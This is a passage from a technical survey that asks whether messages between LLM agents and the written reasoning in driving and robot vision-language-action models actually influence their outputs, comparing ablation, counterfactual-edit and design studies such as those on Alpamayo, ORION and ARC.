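Reading the messages agents send doesn't show whether they influenced the agents that received them. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Efficient and Explainable Communication Topologies for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, removed communication links from teams of agents running on Qwen3-8B. With one kind of team, removing a selected three quarters of the links while keeping every agent changed average accuracy over six benchmarks from 89.6% to 90.1%. Removing links at random usually lowered accuracy on the two benchmarks where they tried it, so some of the messages probably mattered.

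Their logs show why many did not. One problem asks how long a painter needs to finish 12 rooms at 7 hours each, with 5 already painted. A "math solver" and a "mathematical analyst" each received only the question and answered 49. A "programming expert" also received the analyst's work, and an "inspector" received the work of both the analyst and the programming expert. Both answered 49 too. After the researchers removed the analyst, the other three still answered 49. All of them had the question and could solve it, so their agreement doesn't show whether any of them used a message.

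Another log seems to show a harmful message. Dave has 59 files and 15 apps on his phone, deletes some of each, and has 30 files and 12 apps left. The question is how many apps he deleted. The analyst subtracted 12 from 59 and got 47. The programming expert and the inspector received this work and repeated the mistake, and the team answered 47. When the researchers removed the programming expert, the team correctly answered 3.

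But the analyst received only the question in both runs, so removing an agent whose messages it never received can't explain why it got the answer right the second time. The two runs used separate random samples, and Li, He and colleagues warn against attributing the correction to the removal alone. The same randomness affects their score for each link, which compares five runs with the link and five without. Because they set negative effects to zero, a link that does nothing will sometimes get a positive score by chance, with no negative scores to balance it.

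Li, Yang and colleagues avoided part of this problem by freezing every agent's first answer before any message arrived. They then looked at pairs in which one agent was right and the other wrong. For Qwen3-4B on MedQA, the results were:

| Message | Wrong answers corrected by a right sender (%) | Right answers kept despite a wrong sender (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 98.3 |
| Answer only | 38.8 | 80.2 |
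| Full reasoning | 80.2 | 42.2 |

An agent that received full reasoning usually switched to the sender's answer, whether or not it was right. Overall accuracy hardly changed because the corrections and the new mistakes nearly cancelled out. Neither a better score nor an unchanged one shows whether agents use each other's messages.

The receiver's instructions also affect how it uses messages. When the researchers told it to check each outside claim against the problem before deciding, full reasoning corrected only 56.9% of wrong answers, but 67.2% of right answers stayed right. Results about message use therefore depend on the prompt as well as the kind of message.

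The share of answers that change after agents receive a message should be compared with a baseline. *Safe to Omit, Worth Omitting?* (2026) gave agents a message about a different question, which changed 4% to 30% of their answers. Moving the multiple-choice options down one position changed 7% to 75%. Some agents change their answers so easily that a change after a message is weak evidence that they used its content.

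Other replacements can isolate particular features of a text message. *SwarmSafe-Delta* (2026), a study of agent safety, froze a coordinator's message and then delivered it, hid it, replaced it with neutral text of the same length, changed the sender's name, or delivered it only after the receiving agent had committed to an action. The late message can't have influenced that action, so any difference between the late-message and no-message results must come from something else, such as random sampling. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026), one condition shows an agent its own text as if its partner had written it, which keeps the apparent sender but changes the content.

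### Tasks that make the test informative

The most informative tasks give the sender information that the receiver needs and can't work out or remember. Invented names and codes work well. Before testing the messages, researchers should check that the receiver does no better than chance when it lacks the information, and that it succeeds when the information is in its prompt. Without the second check, a failure might only mean that the task is too hard.

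The sender shouldn't be able to answer alone either. If it can, a message containing only its answer will look as useful as one containing the information it was supposed to share. Splitting the problem between the agents, as with the slots and codes, prevents this. Then, if the experimenter changes one of the sender's facts, a receiver that uses that fact should switch to one particular new answer.

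Researchers could run this test on realistic work, such as fixing a program when one agent sees only the failing tests and another sees only the source code. They could change which test fails and check whether the second agent edits a different function. If both agents had all the files, as is common in practice, the second agent could find the fault itself, and the results would show much less about whether it uses the first agent's messages. But agents that need messages when the files are split may still ignore them when both have all the files, so researchers also need to test the arrangement that people will actually use.

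## Judging opposed results on reasoning text in driving and robot models

A driving model that writes out its reasoning is much like an agent that has all the files, because the part that plans the path usually receives the camera images as well as the text. This kind of system, called a vision-language-action model (VLA), takes in images and text and outputs movements for a car or a robot. Several research groups have tested whether the reasoning text affects those movements, and they have reached opposite conclusions, sometimes about the same model.

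### How Alpamayo turns images and text into a path

Alpamayo, a family of open driving VLAs from NVIDIA, appears in four of the six studies compared here. Kim, Son and colleagues (2026), in *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs*, describe how the 10-billion-parameter version 1.5 works:

1. A vision-language model takes in a single sequence made up of images from several cameras, the car's recent motion and a text prompt.
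2. It extends the sequence with a short explanation, for example that the car should slow down for a red light.
3. Each of its layers keeps a key-value cache of the whole sequence, like the caches some agents pass to each other.
4. A second network, the action expert, starts from random noise and refines it in ten steps into values for acceleration and curvature, which the system converts into a path.

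Each layer of the action expert can attend to the whole cache of the matching layer in the vision-language model. The expert can therefore plan from the explanation, from the images and recent motion, or from any mixture of these, so the design lets it bypass the explanation. Even when the expert attends to the explanation, the meaning of the words may not affect the plan. The model computed the stored states for those words with the images already in context, so the states can carry visual information too.

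Kim and colleagues used 100 driving clips to estimate which parts of the vision-language model matter for writing the explanation and which matter for planning the path. In the late layers, the parts that matter for writing worked mainly on text, while those that matter for the path worked on images, motion and text. This suggests that the path draws on all three sources, but it doesn't show whether the path would change if the explanation were different.

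Other VLAs connect text and action differently. AutoVLA writes its reasoning first and then its path as action tokens, so the text is part of the context for every action token. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene and condenses the result into one planning vector. OneVL plans from hidden reasoning vectors, which an auxiliary decoder turns into readable text. That text is on a side branch, so editing it can't change the path.

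### Six studies and their results

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, trained driving models on DriveMind, a dataset they built for the study, and concluded that the reasoning was a by-product. Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, hid the reasoning in already trained models and also found that the models depended little on it. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, contradicted Alpamayo's reasoning in a single scene, and the model's path stayed the same.

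*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Alpamayo 1.5's text strongly affects how it drives, while the meaning of ORION's text does not affect its driving. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) finds mostly weak effects in four models. *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) finds that false reasoning ruined a model's navigation.

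The table compares their designs and main results.

| Study | Model | Intervention | Scenes | Loop | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL trained on DriveMind | Train without reasoning | 2,800 | Closed | Driving score | 92.4 → 92.6 |
| Song and colleagues | Same | Insert a contradictory decision | 2,800 | Closed | Driving score | 92.4 → 92.2 |
| Wagner and colleagues | Alpamayo 1.5 | Hide the reasoning | Test split of a 1,000-scene set | Open | Manoeuvre score, 0–10 | 4.69 → 4.81 |
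| Chembu and colleagues | Alpamayo 1.5 | Insert contradictory reasoning | 1 | Open | Planned path | Unchanged |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Alpamayo 1.5 | Insert text about an absent car | 1 route, 7 runs | Closed | Distance driven in 5.9 s | −20.1 m |
| Nguyen and colleagues | ORION | Insert braking text, intact or shuffled | 1 route, 1 run | Open | Planned distance at 3 s | −0.44 m or −0.43 m |
| Manalu and colleagues | Alpamayo 1.5 | Delete the reasoning | Up to 349 | Open | Path change beyond a paraphrase | 0.005 m |
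| Manalu and colleagues | Alpamayo 1.5 | Rewrite the decision | Up to 349 | Open | Path change beyond a paraphrase | 0.639 m |
| Lin and colleagues | Li Auto model | Insert false reasoning | Held-out test set | Open | Navigation F1 | 72.14% → 11.84% |
| Lin and colleagues | Same | Insert false reasoning | Held-out test set | Open | Path error | 1.83 → 2.00 m |

### DriveMind: planning from past motion

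DriveMind has about 50,000 samples from recordings of real driving. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning for each sample after receiving a description of the scene and the path the human driver took. Song and colleagues then trained versions of Qwen2.5-VL, a general vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on different parts of the data. The "textual priors" in the table are the car's speed, past positions and route, given to the model as text.

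| What the model had | Closed-loop score | Path error (m) | Collisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 92.38 | 0.33 | 2.15 |
| No reasoning | 92.60 | 0.33 | 2.55 |
| No reasoning or images | 92.54 | 0.32 | 2.45 |
| No past positions | 87.93 | 0.78 | 5.09 |
| No textual priors | 79.19 | 2.26 | 6.58 |

The model without images drove about as well as the complete one, much like the nuScenes planner that needed only its speed and a command. But each row of the table is a separately trained model, so the results don't show whether the complete model ignores the reasoning it writes. Manalu and colleagues make this objection, and add that the study includes no test in which the reasoning of a fixed model is edited.

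In one test, Song and colleagues took the complete model, replaced the decision at the end of its reasoning with an incompatible one from another scenario, and let it continue. The score fell only from 92.38 to 92.17. However, replacing the camera images with a contradictory scene left the score at 92.27, so the score is too insensitive to show whether the model relies on the stated decision. The model's description and analysis of the scene also stayed in its reasoning, so the context still included reasons for the original decision.

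A different test is more convincing because it doesn't depend on an insensitive driving score. Without changing the images, the researchers mirrored the sideways movement in the car's recorded history, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right. In every sample they inspected, the model wrote correct reasoning for one direction but planned a path in the other, following the altered history.

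They also report that, in the final layer, 27% of the planned path's attention went to the textual priors, 19% to the reasoning and under 2% to the images. They take this as evidence that reasoning and planning are almost entirely disconnected. But 19% is a substantial share, and attention weights are also a poor measure of how much a model uses an input.

### KITScenes LongTail: hiding the reasoning

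Wagner and colleagues built the KITScenes LongTail dataset to capture scenes in which a driver has something to reason about. It contains a thousand scenarios with road closures, accidents, bad weather and other rare conditions. A planned path scores up to 10 if it resembles an expert's, up to 7 if it has the wrong speed, up to 4 if it is reasonable but ignores the instruction, and 0 for a crash.

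Researchers hid the reasoning words from the action expert in the Alpamayo models, stopped AutoVLA from writing any reasoning, and removed OneVL's hidden reasoning vectors.

| Model | Score, with → without reasoning | Path error (m), with → without |
|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 4.69 → 4.81 | 3.30 → 2.95 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 5.06 → 5.10 | 2.51 → 2.44 |
| AutoVLA | 3.13 → 3.30 | 22.12 → 21.28 |
| OneVL | 3.91 → 3.85 | 3.70 → 3.75 |

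Three models improved slightly, but most of the changes are close to the variation between runs, so it is safer to say that removing the reasoning did no measurable harm. AutoVLA's result is the least informative because its average path error was over 20 metres, which shows that the model was failing on this data with or without reasoning. UniAD, which writes no reasoning, had an error of 10.9 metres. The OneVL result concerns the model's hidden vectors, not the text it displays.

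The researchers also made the two Alpamayo models choose their words more and more randomly, until the reasoning was nonsense. The match between text and path fell sharply, but the driving score fell much less.

Carrying out the actions that each model's text described, using a simple model of how a car moves, improved the average score of eight of the ten models tested, including AutoVLA (from 3.13 to 3.90). The text often contained a better plan than the path the model produced, which would be hard to explain if the path had followed the text. For Alpamayo 1.5, the stated actions scored lower than the model's own path (4.30 against 4.69).

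### CausalDriveBench: one scene

CausalDriveBench consists mostly of questions about cause and effect in driving scenes. Across 13 models, accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with path error (r = −0.1). Models that answer the questions well therefore don't necessarily produce accurate paths, but the correlation doesn't show whether any model's path depends on its reasoning.

In a small probe, Chembu and colleagues replaced the reasoning with texts that called for mutually inconsistent manoeuvres. They also masked different parts of the input. Alpamayo 1.5 planned the same path every time, and OpenREAD did so whenever it had the images. Chembu and colleagues describe the result as an existence proof on one representative scene, and it can't show more than that.

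The result is still odd because it held in every masking configuration. If the action expert has little else to go on, contradictory text should have some effect, as it did in the two larger studies of the same model. The inserted text may never have reached the cache that the action expert uses. A probe like this therefore needs a positive control, an edit known to change the path.

### VLADriveBench: text that makes the car brake

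Nguyen and colleagues at Uber first checked their method by removing each model's own reasoning and putting the same words back through the insertion procedure. The planned path did not change at all in any of the 24 experiments.

They then gave Alpamayo 1.5 false reasoning on an empty simulated city road. Text about a pedestrian shortened the distance it planned to cover in the next two seconds by 0.35 metres on average, and text about a car shortened it by 0.39 metres. An instruction to accelerate lengthened it by 0.08 metres. Results were similar on a second, suburban road. The direction of these changes shows that the path responded to the meaning of the text.

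When the model drove the car, the small differences added up. After 5.9 seconds, the car had covered 20.1 metres less with the text about another car than without it. The instruction to accelerate made no measurable difference on the same road (+0.2 metres, with a range of −0.6 to +1.1). But on the suburban road, the model got stuck in all four ordinary trials, often after writing about speed bumps or animals that weren't there. It completed the route in every trial with the instruction to accelerate.

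ORION responded to text in a different way. Its developers had presented examples in *ORION* (2025) in which the path followed the "reasoning instruction", and Nguyen and colleagues also found close agreement between the two. But of the texts they wrote by hand, the only one that made ORION brake harder was the one telling it to accelerate. They then took a text that ORION had written while braking and inserted it throughout another run:

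| Inserted text | Steps with a shorter planned distance (%) | Average change at 3 s (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Original braking text | 81.9 | −0.437 |
| Same words in random order | 81.4 | −0.429 |
| The word "depicts", repeated | 90.4 | −0.846 |

ORION's reasoning text affected its path, but not through the text's meaning. A simple ablation would have suggested that ORION uses its reasoning, and comparing the text with the driving would have made ORION look like the more faithful of the two models.

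### Edits compared with a paraphrase

Manalu and colleagues tested four models on recorded driving scenes. Any new wording can disturb a model, so they measured how far each edit moved the path and subtracted how far a paraphrase moved it. If an edit moves the path by 0.9 metres and a paraphrase moves it by 0.3, the effect is 0.6 metres. The table gives the average effect in metres. The last column shows how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras.

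| Model and dataset | Text deleted | Text replaced with filler | Decision from another scene | Decision rewritten | Decision negated | Blank cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM | 0.450 | 0.393 | 0.012 | 0.196 | 0.016 | 2.37 |
| ORION, DriveLM | 0.178 | 0.194 | 0.022 | −0.018 | 0.107 | 2.41 |
| AutoVLA, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.667 | 0.440 | 0.112 | 0.261 | 0.037 | 2.58 |
| Alpamayo R1, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.219 | 0.027 | 0.070 | 0.483 | 0.101 | 3.24 |
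| Alpamayo 1.5, PhysicalAI-AV | 0.005 | 0.098 | 0.475 | 0.639 | 0.600 | 3.28 |

Removing the reasoning text affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its content did. Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting its reasoning moved the path no more than rewording it did, but all three changes to the decision moved the path by about half a metre or more.

The paper describes the link between reasoning and action as weak because even the largest effect for Alpamayo 1.5 was 19% of the effect of blanking the cameras. But extreme replacements such as blank cameras can exaggerate an input's importance, so 19% of that effect may still be considerable. The measure also records only how far the path moved, not whether it moved as the new text implied, so the direction found by Nguyen and colleagues adds important information.

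### False reasoning and navigation

Lin and colleagues at the carmaker Li Auto used the company's driving data to train models for two tasks, giving a direction command and planning a path to a target. In both tasks, the model writes its reasoning before its answer. The researchers replaced this reasoning either with a fixed text that didn't fit the scene or with the model's own text after randomly inverting the directions in it.

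| Reasoning | Navigation F1 (%) | Average path error (m) | Error at the end of the path (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own | 72.14 | 1.83 | 3.17 |
| Fixed, mismatched | 11.84 | 2.00 | 3.48 |
| Own, directions inverted | 16.80 | 1.88 | 3.27 |

The direction commands clearly depended on the text. With inverted directions, the average path error rose by just 0.05 metres, so path planning did not suffer comparable degradation, although Lin and colleagues write that it did.

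The other measurements show the same contrast. Replacing the reasoning with padding lowered the average log probability of the correct direction command by 1.81, making it about six times less likely. For the path, the drop was only 0.09, a factor of about 1.1. This is probably because the reasoning often names the direction, which the model then only has to repeat in its command, but never contains the coordinates of a path. A low F1 score shows only that the commands were wrong, so it would have helped to report how often they matched the *inserted* direction.

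### Which explanations fit the data

The best-supported explanation for the opposed results is that removing reasoning text affects the model differently from editing it. Manalu and colleagues tested both on Alpamayo 1.5, using the same scenes and measure, and only the edits had a clear effect. Wagner and colleagues mostly removed or garbled the text, while Nguyen and colleagues inserted a specific false claim, so their results for this model are compatible. Accurate text probably tells the action expert little that it can't get from the images and recent motion, and false text pulls it away from them.

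This doesn't explain the one-scene probe, which used edits and found no effect. Normal variation between scenes wouldn't easily explain it either, because several contradictory texts all left the path unchanged. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, the average effect of text about the absent car was about as large as the standard deviation between steps. If the effects followed a bell curve, the text would have failed to slow the car in only about one step in seven.

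Some measures also miss effects that others detect. False reasoning greatly lowered the navigation score in the Li Auto study but barely changed the path error. An average can hide a rare but serious change. If the inverted text sent one path in a hundred the wrong way and added five metres to its error, the average would rise by 0.05 metres, the rise that Lin and colleagues observed. A tiny effect on every path could produce the same figures. The KITScenes score has a similar weakness. If the instruction is to turn right, a path that goes straight and one that turns left can both score 4, and improvements in some scenes can cancel out losses in others. Wagner and colleagues report only averages, so whether this happened when they hid the reasoning is unknown.

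Measures of agreement between text and path vary just as much. For Alpamayo 1.5 alone, there are three very different figures:

- Wagner and colleagues found that it carried out all its stated actions in 15.9% of scenarios.
- Manalu and colleagues found that it went to the side it had stated in 71 of 155 scenes, or 46%.
- Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, found that the path matched the text in 74% of cases.

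The first figure is low partly because four actions have to match. Each matched 61% of the time on average, and if the matches were independent, all four would match in only 14% of scenarios. The second figure depends on whether the path ends to the left or right of where the car was pointing. On a road that bends left, a car can move right within its lane and still end up on the left. When Yu and colleagues gave automatic judges the lane positions as well as the raw path coordinates, the judges' F1 score for detecting mismatches rose from between 0.56 and 0.62 to between 0.65 and 0.82. Their 74% figure comes from people's judgments, but covers only the 100 of 150 texts that people had first judged accurate, safe and coherent.

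None of these figures measures whether a model uses its reasoning text. On DriveLM, AutoVLA's path went to the side stated in its text in 187 of 202 scenes, far more often than Alpamayo 1.5's, yet inserting another scene's decision hardly changed the path. AutoVLA's prompt includes a driving instruction, which could easily determine both the text and the path.

Architecture explains part of the disagreement. It is enough to judge OneVL's displayed text, and two studies agree that ORION responds to something other than the meaning of its reasoning. But a direct connection between text and action doesn't guarantee that the text's content affects the action. AutoVLA has such a connection, yet its actions mostly don't depend on the content of its text. The Li Auto model also writes its output after its reasoning, and that output follows the text closely when the text gives a direction. Architecture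 also can't explain why results differ for the same version of Alpamayo.

Training probably matters too, though it is unclear which part. Nguyen and colleagues found effects three to five times weaker in Alpamayo R1 than in version 1.5. They attribute the difference to the newer model's reinforcement learning, which rewarded agreement between text and path, but they also say that version 1.5 has a stronger vision-language model and more training data. Manalu and colleagues say that the two models differ only in the final stage of training and that R1 had no reinforcement learning, whereas Yu and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as part of R1's training. Its effect on the use of reasoning will stay uncertain until someone trains otherwise identical models with and without it.

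Some evidence suggests that the choice of scene contributes to the opposed results. Nguyen and colleagues used empty roads so that nothing visible would compete with the text, in a simulator that Alpamayo had not encountered in training. They warn that the effects they measured are probably upper bounds. They also tested roads with obstacles alongside text that described the road as clear, and report that the text's influence depended on how conspicuous the obstacle was. But Manalu and colleagues found that edits to the text affected Alpamayo 1.5 in real scenes in its native format, so the unfamiliar simulator can't be the whole explanation. In the KITScenes study, the text was not indispensable even in rare and difficult scenes.

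There is less evidence that the plausibility of the inserted text matters. The Alpamayo R1 results fit the idea. Rewriting the model's decision moved the path by 0.483 metres, while using a decision from another scene, which might mention a vehicle that isn't there, moved it by only 0.070 metres. But Alpamayo 1.5 responded strongly to both kinds of text, and it braked for a car that was clearly absent. In the Li Auto study, the text that didn't fit the scene did slightly more damage than the plausible text. The edits also call for manoeuvre changes of different sizes, so a fair test would compare plausible and implausible texts that call for the same manoeuvre.

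### Deciding first and explaining afterwards

Lin and colleagues also reversed the order. In their "decide-then-explain" design, the model gives its action first and its reasoning second. In symbols, with images v, prompt p, decision d and reasoning r, the usual order is

P(r | v, p) × P(d | r, v, p)

and the reversed order is

P(d | v, p) × P(r | d, v, p)

The reasoning r appears in the formula for the decision only in the first case. In the second case, the model writes the explanation after the action. A model that writes one token at a time can't use tokens it hasn't yet written, so the explanation can't have caused the action. The 0.00 contribution listed for reasoning under this design in the paper's tables follows from the order of the output and isn't a finding about the model.

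Performance nevertheless improved. The robot results come from OpenVLA, an open robot model, on LIBERO-90, a set of simulated manipulation tasks.

| Task | No reasoning | Reasoning first | Action first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation F1 (%) | 73.49 | 72.14 | 74.50 |
| Path error (m) | 1.82 | 1.83 | 1.80 |
| Robot tasks completed (%) | 62.0 | 67.1 | 69.2 |

Training a model on explanations can improve its actions even if it produces each explanation too late to affect the action. Learning to explain why a car should turn left adjusts the same network that chooses the turn, and may teach it to represent the relevant parts of the scene. Training text about other scenes would then influence the action through the model's weights.

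The order of reasoning and action also affects how the model learns to decide. With reasoning first, the model trains on correct reasoning that may already name the right direction, so it can learn to copy that direction and rely less on the images. In use, it has to rely on its own reasoning, which may be wrong. With the action first, it must learn to decide from the images and prompt. In the navigation task, blacking out the images reduced the probability of the correct command by a factor of about 1.3 for the model that reasoned first and about 3.6 for the model that acted first.

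These models were trained separately, so the difference could come from training, from the order used at inference, or from both. Lin and colleagues also trained one navigation model on an equal mixture of the two orders. It scored 71.71% when it reasoned first and 74.04% when it acted first. Since the weights were the same, this is good evidence that reasoning first hurt performance somewhat on that task.

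The benefit of writing reasoning first depends on the quality of the reasoning and the strength of the model. It raised a weaker model's navigation score from 63.73% to 68.89%. Training the stronger model on more concise, better organised reasoning lowered its path error with reasoning first to 1.74 metres, below the 1.80 metres with the action first. The researchers prefer putting the action first partly because such reasoning is expensive to produce. On the robot tasks, reasoning first also did much better than no reasoning. The paper reports no edits to the robot's text, so the gain could come from training on explanations, from using them, or from both.

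An explanation written after the action can describe the scene correctly, and may even identify what the action depended on. But the model already has the action in context, so it can easily justify whatever it has just done. Forcing a different action and reading the new explanation would show how readily it does this. Correcting the explanation cannot change that action, although it could affect the next one if the system keeps the text in its context.

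## Designing systems whose output depends on the intermediate

Writing out its reasoning before acting lets a model use that reasoning but doesn't force it to. Designers have tried to make the output depend more on the intermediate by removing other routes from input to output, making the intermediate more useful to the final stage, and rewarding models whose actions match their written reasoning. Only the first method offers any guarantee before the system is tested.

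### Giving the final stage only the intermediate

A driving model that reasons in text usually plans from both the text M and the images X, so its output Y follows P(Y | M, X). A designer can instead build a final stage that has no access to the images, so that the output follows P(Y | M). *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) describes a strict version for driving. The system generates a scene description from the image, a justification from the description, a short decision such as "yield, keep lane" from the justification, and a path from the decision alone.

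They treat this chain as an ideal, but their own planner keeps the image in context. A planner that received only "keep lane" would have no information about whether the lane bends. The designer could add the lane's shape to the intermediate, but each addition makes the intermediate harder to read. Weng and colleagues found a similar tradeoff. Their planner's path error was twice as high with only readable boxes as with unreadable query vectors.

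Removing the other routes from input to output also doesn't stop leakage. Concept bottleneck models have no such routes, but they still need measures to keep extra information out of the scores, such as the penalty that Almudévar and colleagues add.

### Letting a solver compute the answer

The final stage can also be an ordinary program. In *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023), Lyu and colleagues had a language model translate a question into code with comments, and a solver such as a Python interpreter ran the code to get the answer. Suppose Ana has 12 apples, gives away 5 and buys 2 bags of 3. The model might write:

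`left = 12 - 5`
`total = left + 2 * 3`

The interpreter returns 13. If someone changes the 5 to a 4, it returns 14. The interpreter never receives the question, so establishing this dependence requires no experiment.

The guarantee covers only the code. The interpreter skips the comments, so they can be wrong without affecting the answer. The code also may not reflect how the model arrived at it. A model that remembered the answer from training data could write `total = 13`, or work backwards to `12 + 1`, and the interpreter would return 13 either way. A tester can look for this by changing a number in the *question* and checking whether the matching number in the code changes while the rest stays the same.

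The tool that Somov and colleagues gave their models works similarly. It made answers follow edits more consistently but reduced accuracy somewhat.

Robots can also work this way. *PARC* (Puthumanaillam, Sun et al., 2026) mentions earlier systems in which a language model writes a program that combines perception and control, and others that pass geometric constraints to a motion optimiser. A solver needs its input in a formal language, which is much better suited to specifying where to place a cup than to judging whether a pedestrian is about to cross.

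### One vector between reasoning and action

*Pelican-Unify 1.0* (2026), from the Beijing Innovation Center of Humanoid Robotics, describes a robot model with a narrow connection between reasoning and action. A vision-language model takes in the instruction, camera frames, and the robot's state and past actions, then writes a text about how the scene should change and how the robot should move. A learned projection turns the hidden state at the end of the text into a single vector, z. A second network uses z to generate a video of the expected future together with the robot's next actions.

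This connection is narrow, but nobody can read what passes through it. The vision-language model computes z with the camera frames in context, so z can contain details of the scene that the text omits. The actions could depend heavily on z and very little on the text.

Information from images can reach the actions without passing through z, although the paper calls z "the only interface" to the model's understanding and reasoning. The second network also receives the frames observed so far, as the start of the video it must continue, and the video and action parts exchange information through shared attention. The actions could therefore draw on the position of an apple in those frames even if z didn't contain it. The model's average success rate of 93.5% on RoboTwin, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, doesn't show which route the information took.

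Suppose the robot has an apple and a pear in front of it and is told to pick up the apple. A tester could keep the frames and insert the z from a run where it was told to pick up the pear. If the arm then goes to the pear, the action depends on z. The tester could also change "apple" to "pear" in the reasoning text and let the model recompute z. If the arm responds to the swapped z but not to the edited text, the action depends on z but probably not on the words in the reasoning.

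### Making the text more useful

Puthumanaillam and colleagues left open the routes that bypass the text and tried to make the text more useful to the robot. They first fine-tuned π0.5, a VLA for robot arms, with two common kinds of reasoning text, one covering plans and objects and the other naming the current subtask. In both cases, the part of the model that produces actions assigned little attention to the text. They suggest that the model can often predict such text from the image and the instruction, so it can learn to act without using the text.

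The ARC method uses traces with seven parts: state, cause, consequence, effect, action, avoid and completion. In one example, a robot must put a marker in a pot. The trace includes the locations of the marker and pot, the need to grasp the marker before moving it, an instruction to line up the gripper without knocking the marker over, and a note that the task is not yet complete.

These traces were generated from DROID, an existing set of robot demonstrations. Gemini 2.5 Pro described each video and selected important frames. GPT-5.5 then wrote checks on the state of the scene, such as whether the gripper was open, and used the results to write a trace for each selected frame. This produced about 1.2 million labelled frames from 75,000 demonstrations.

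Better text was not enough for π0.5. After training on correct traces alone, its predicted actions changed little when it received conflicting traces for the same scene. The researchers therefore replaced about 5% of the training traces with ones that contradicted the demonstrated action. For these examples, they added a penalty of

max(0, 0.3 − d)²

where d is the average difference between the predicted and demonstrated actions on a normalised scale. A difference of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.04, and a difference of 0.3 or more gives none.

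This penalty teaches the model to do something different, but not to do what the new text says. According to the training settings, the contradictory traces also use a paragraph beginning "Do not grasp the". The model could avoid the penalty by learning to react to that opening and ignore the rest. A better check would use contradictory traces with new wording, each naming a different object, and record whether the arm goes to that object.

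The researchers also applied ARC to Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, which has a larger language component. This model already produced different actions when given conflicting traces, so they omitted the penalty. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed before and after ARC.

| Benchmark | π0.5 | Cosmos3-Nano-Policy |
|---|---|---|
| RoboLab-120, vague instructions | 15.2 → 45.1 | 20.6 → 44.9 |
| RoboLab-120, default instructions | 28.0 → 45.3 | 36.8 → 48.8 |
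| RoboLab-120, specific instructions | 28.1 → 45.0 | 39.7 → 51.2 |
| MolmoSpaces | 17.8 → 45.0 | 39.0 → 57.6 |

On real robots, with three attempts at each task, ARC raised the success rate of π0.5 by 82.2 percentage points. The trace can name an object that the instruction leaves out, and the results for vague instructions suggest that this text contributed to the gain. The original π0.5 completed about half as many tasks with vague instructions as with default ones, while the version with ARC did equally well with both.

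During operation, however, an external model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, writes the trace from the instruction and current camera images, because the robot models' own language components were less reliable at this. The trace therefore draws on the capabilities of a much larger model, which makes it useful to the robot model but also means that the whole gain can't be attributed to the trace format. Success was about the same with other external models, either because they all wrote good traces or because the content mattered little. Giving the fine-tuned robot model a trace from another scene would help distinguish these explanations.

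The action-producing part of π0.5 also assigned much more attention to ARC's traces than to the earlier kinds of text. Puthumanaillam and colleagues caution that attention does not prove causal dependence, but then write that the pattern shows the trace carries information the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because a word can receive a lot of attention even if replacing it with a different word would not change the action.

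### Selecting text that predicts the action

ARC's designers decided what a useful trace should contain. Ganai, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Supervised Bootstrapping of Action-Predictive Embodied Reasoning*, let the model's own predictions decide:

1. Other models, or in one experiment the model itself, write several pieces of reasoning for each demonstration, such as a plan, a list of visible objects and the next movement.
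2. The researchers make varied traces by leaving out pieces at random.
3. They train one model to do two jobs: to write a trace followed by an action, and to write a trace when it already has the action.
4. For each demonstration, this model writes several traces with the expert's action in its context, and the researchers give each trace a weight.
5. They draw one trace at random in proportion to the weights, and train a new model on the selected traces.

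The weight is

w = P(trace, action | scene) / P(trace | scene, action)

Suppose the model writes "move left" with probability 0.1 when given only the scene, and then chooses the expert's action with probability 0.8. When it is also given the action, it writes "move left" with probability 0.2, so the weight is 0.1 × 0.8 / 0.2 = 0.4. An object list that the model writes with probability 0.1 in both cases, and that leads to the expert's action with probability 0.3, has a weight of 0.3. If these are the only two candidates, the method selects "move left" 57% of the time. Dividing by the probability of the trace given the action prevents a trace from scoring well just because it is easy to write once the action is known.

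If the model performed both tasks perfectly, Bayes' rule would give every trace the same weight. The method therefore selects text that helps this particular model predict the action, and that text may not be the most informative.

On LIBERO-90, the selected traces gave a success rate of 79.5%, compared with 78.6% for traces containing every piece and 75.9% for no reasoning. They were also about half as long as the full traces. In a driving test on nuScenes, selection lowered the collision rate from 0.38% with full reasoning to 0.30%. However, when the researchers added subjective weather descriptions to a navigation task, about 37% of the selected traces still included them, compared with about half expected from random omission alone.

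The method's gains on a real robot arm were larger. Across nine tasks, the arm succeeded in an average of 80% of trials after training on selected traces, 63% after training on full traces and 53% after training without reasoning. But Ganai and colleagues switched off the reasoning in all 468 trials to save time, so the actions can't have depended on written reasoning. Training on the text improved the model itself, as it did in the decide-then-explain design.

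They also compared selected and full traces with the reasoning switched on. Selection cut the time per step from over five seconds to about three and helped when there were distracting objects. Faster steps may account for some of this benefit, because the researchers saw objects slip from the gripper when the model responded slowly. An edit test on the final model would show whether it also uses the content of the reasoning text.

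### Rewarding agreement between text and action

A reward can more directly target agreement between text and action. According to Foutter and colleagues, Alpamayo-R1's training used heuristic checks to encourage this agreement. For example, a check might classify a planned path as "slow down" and reward the model if its text matches that label.

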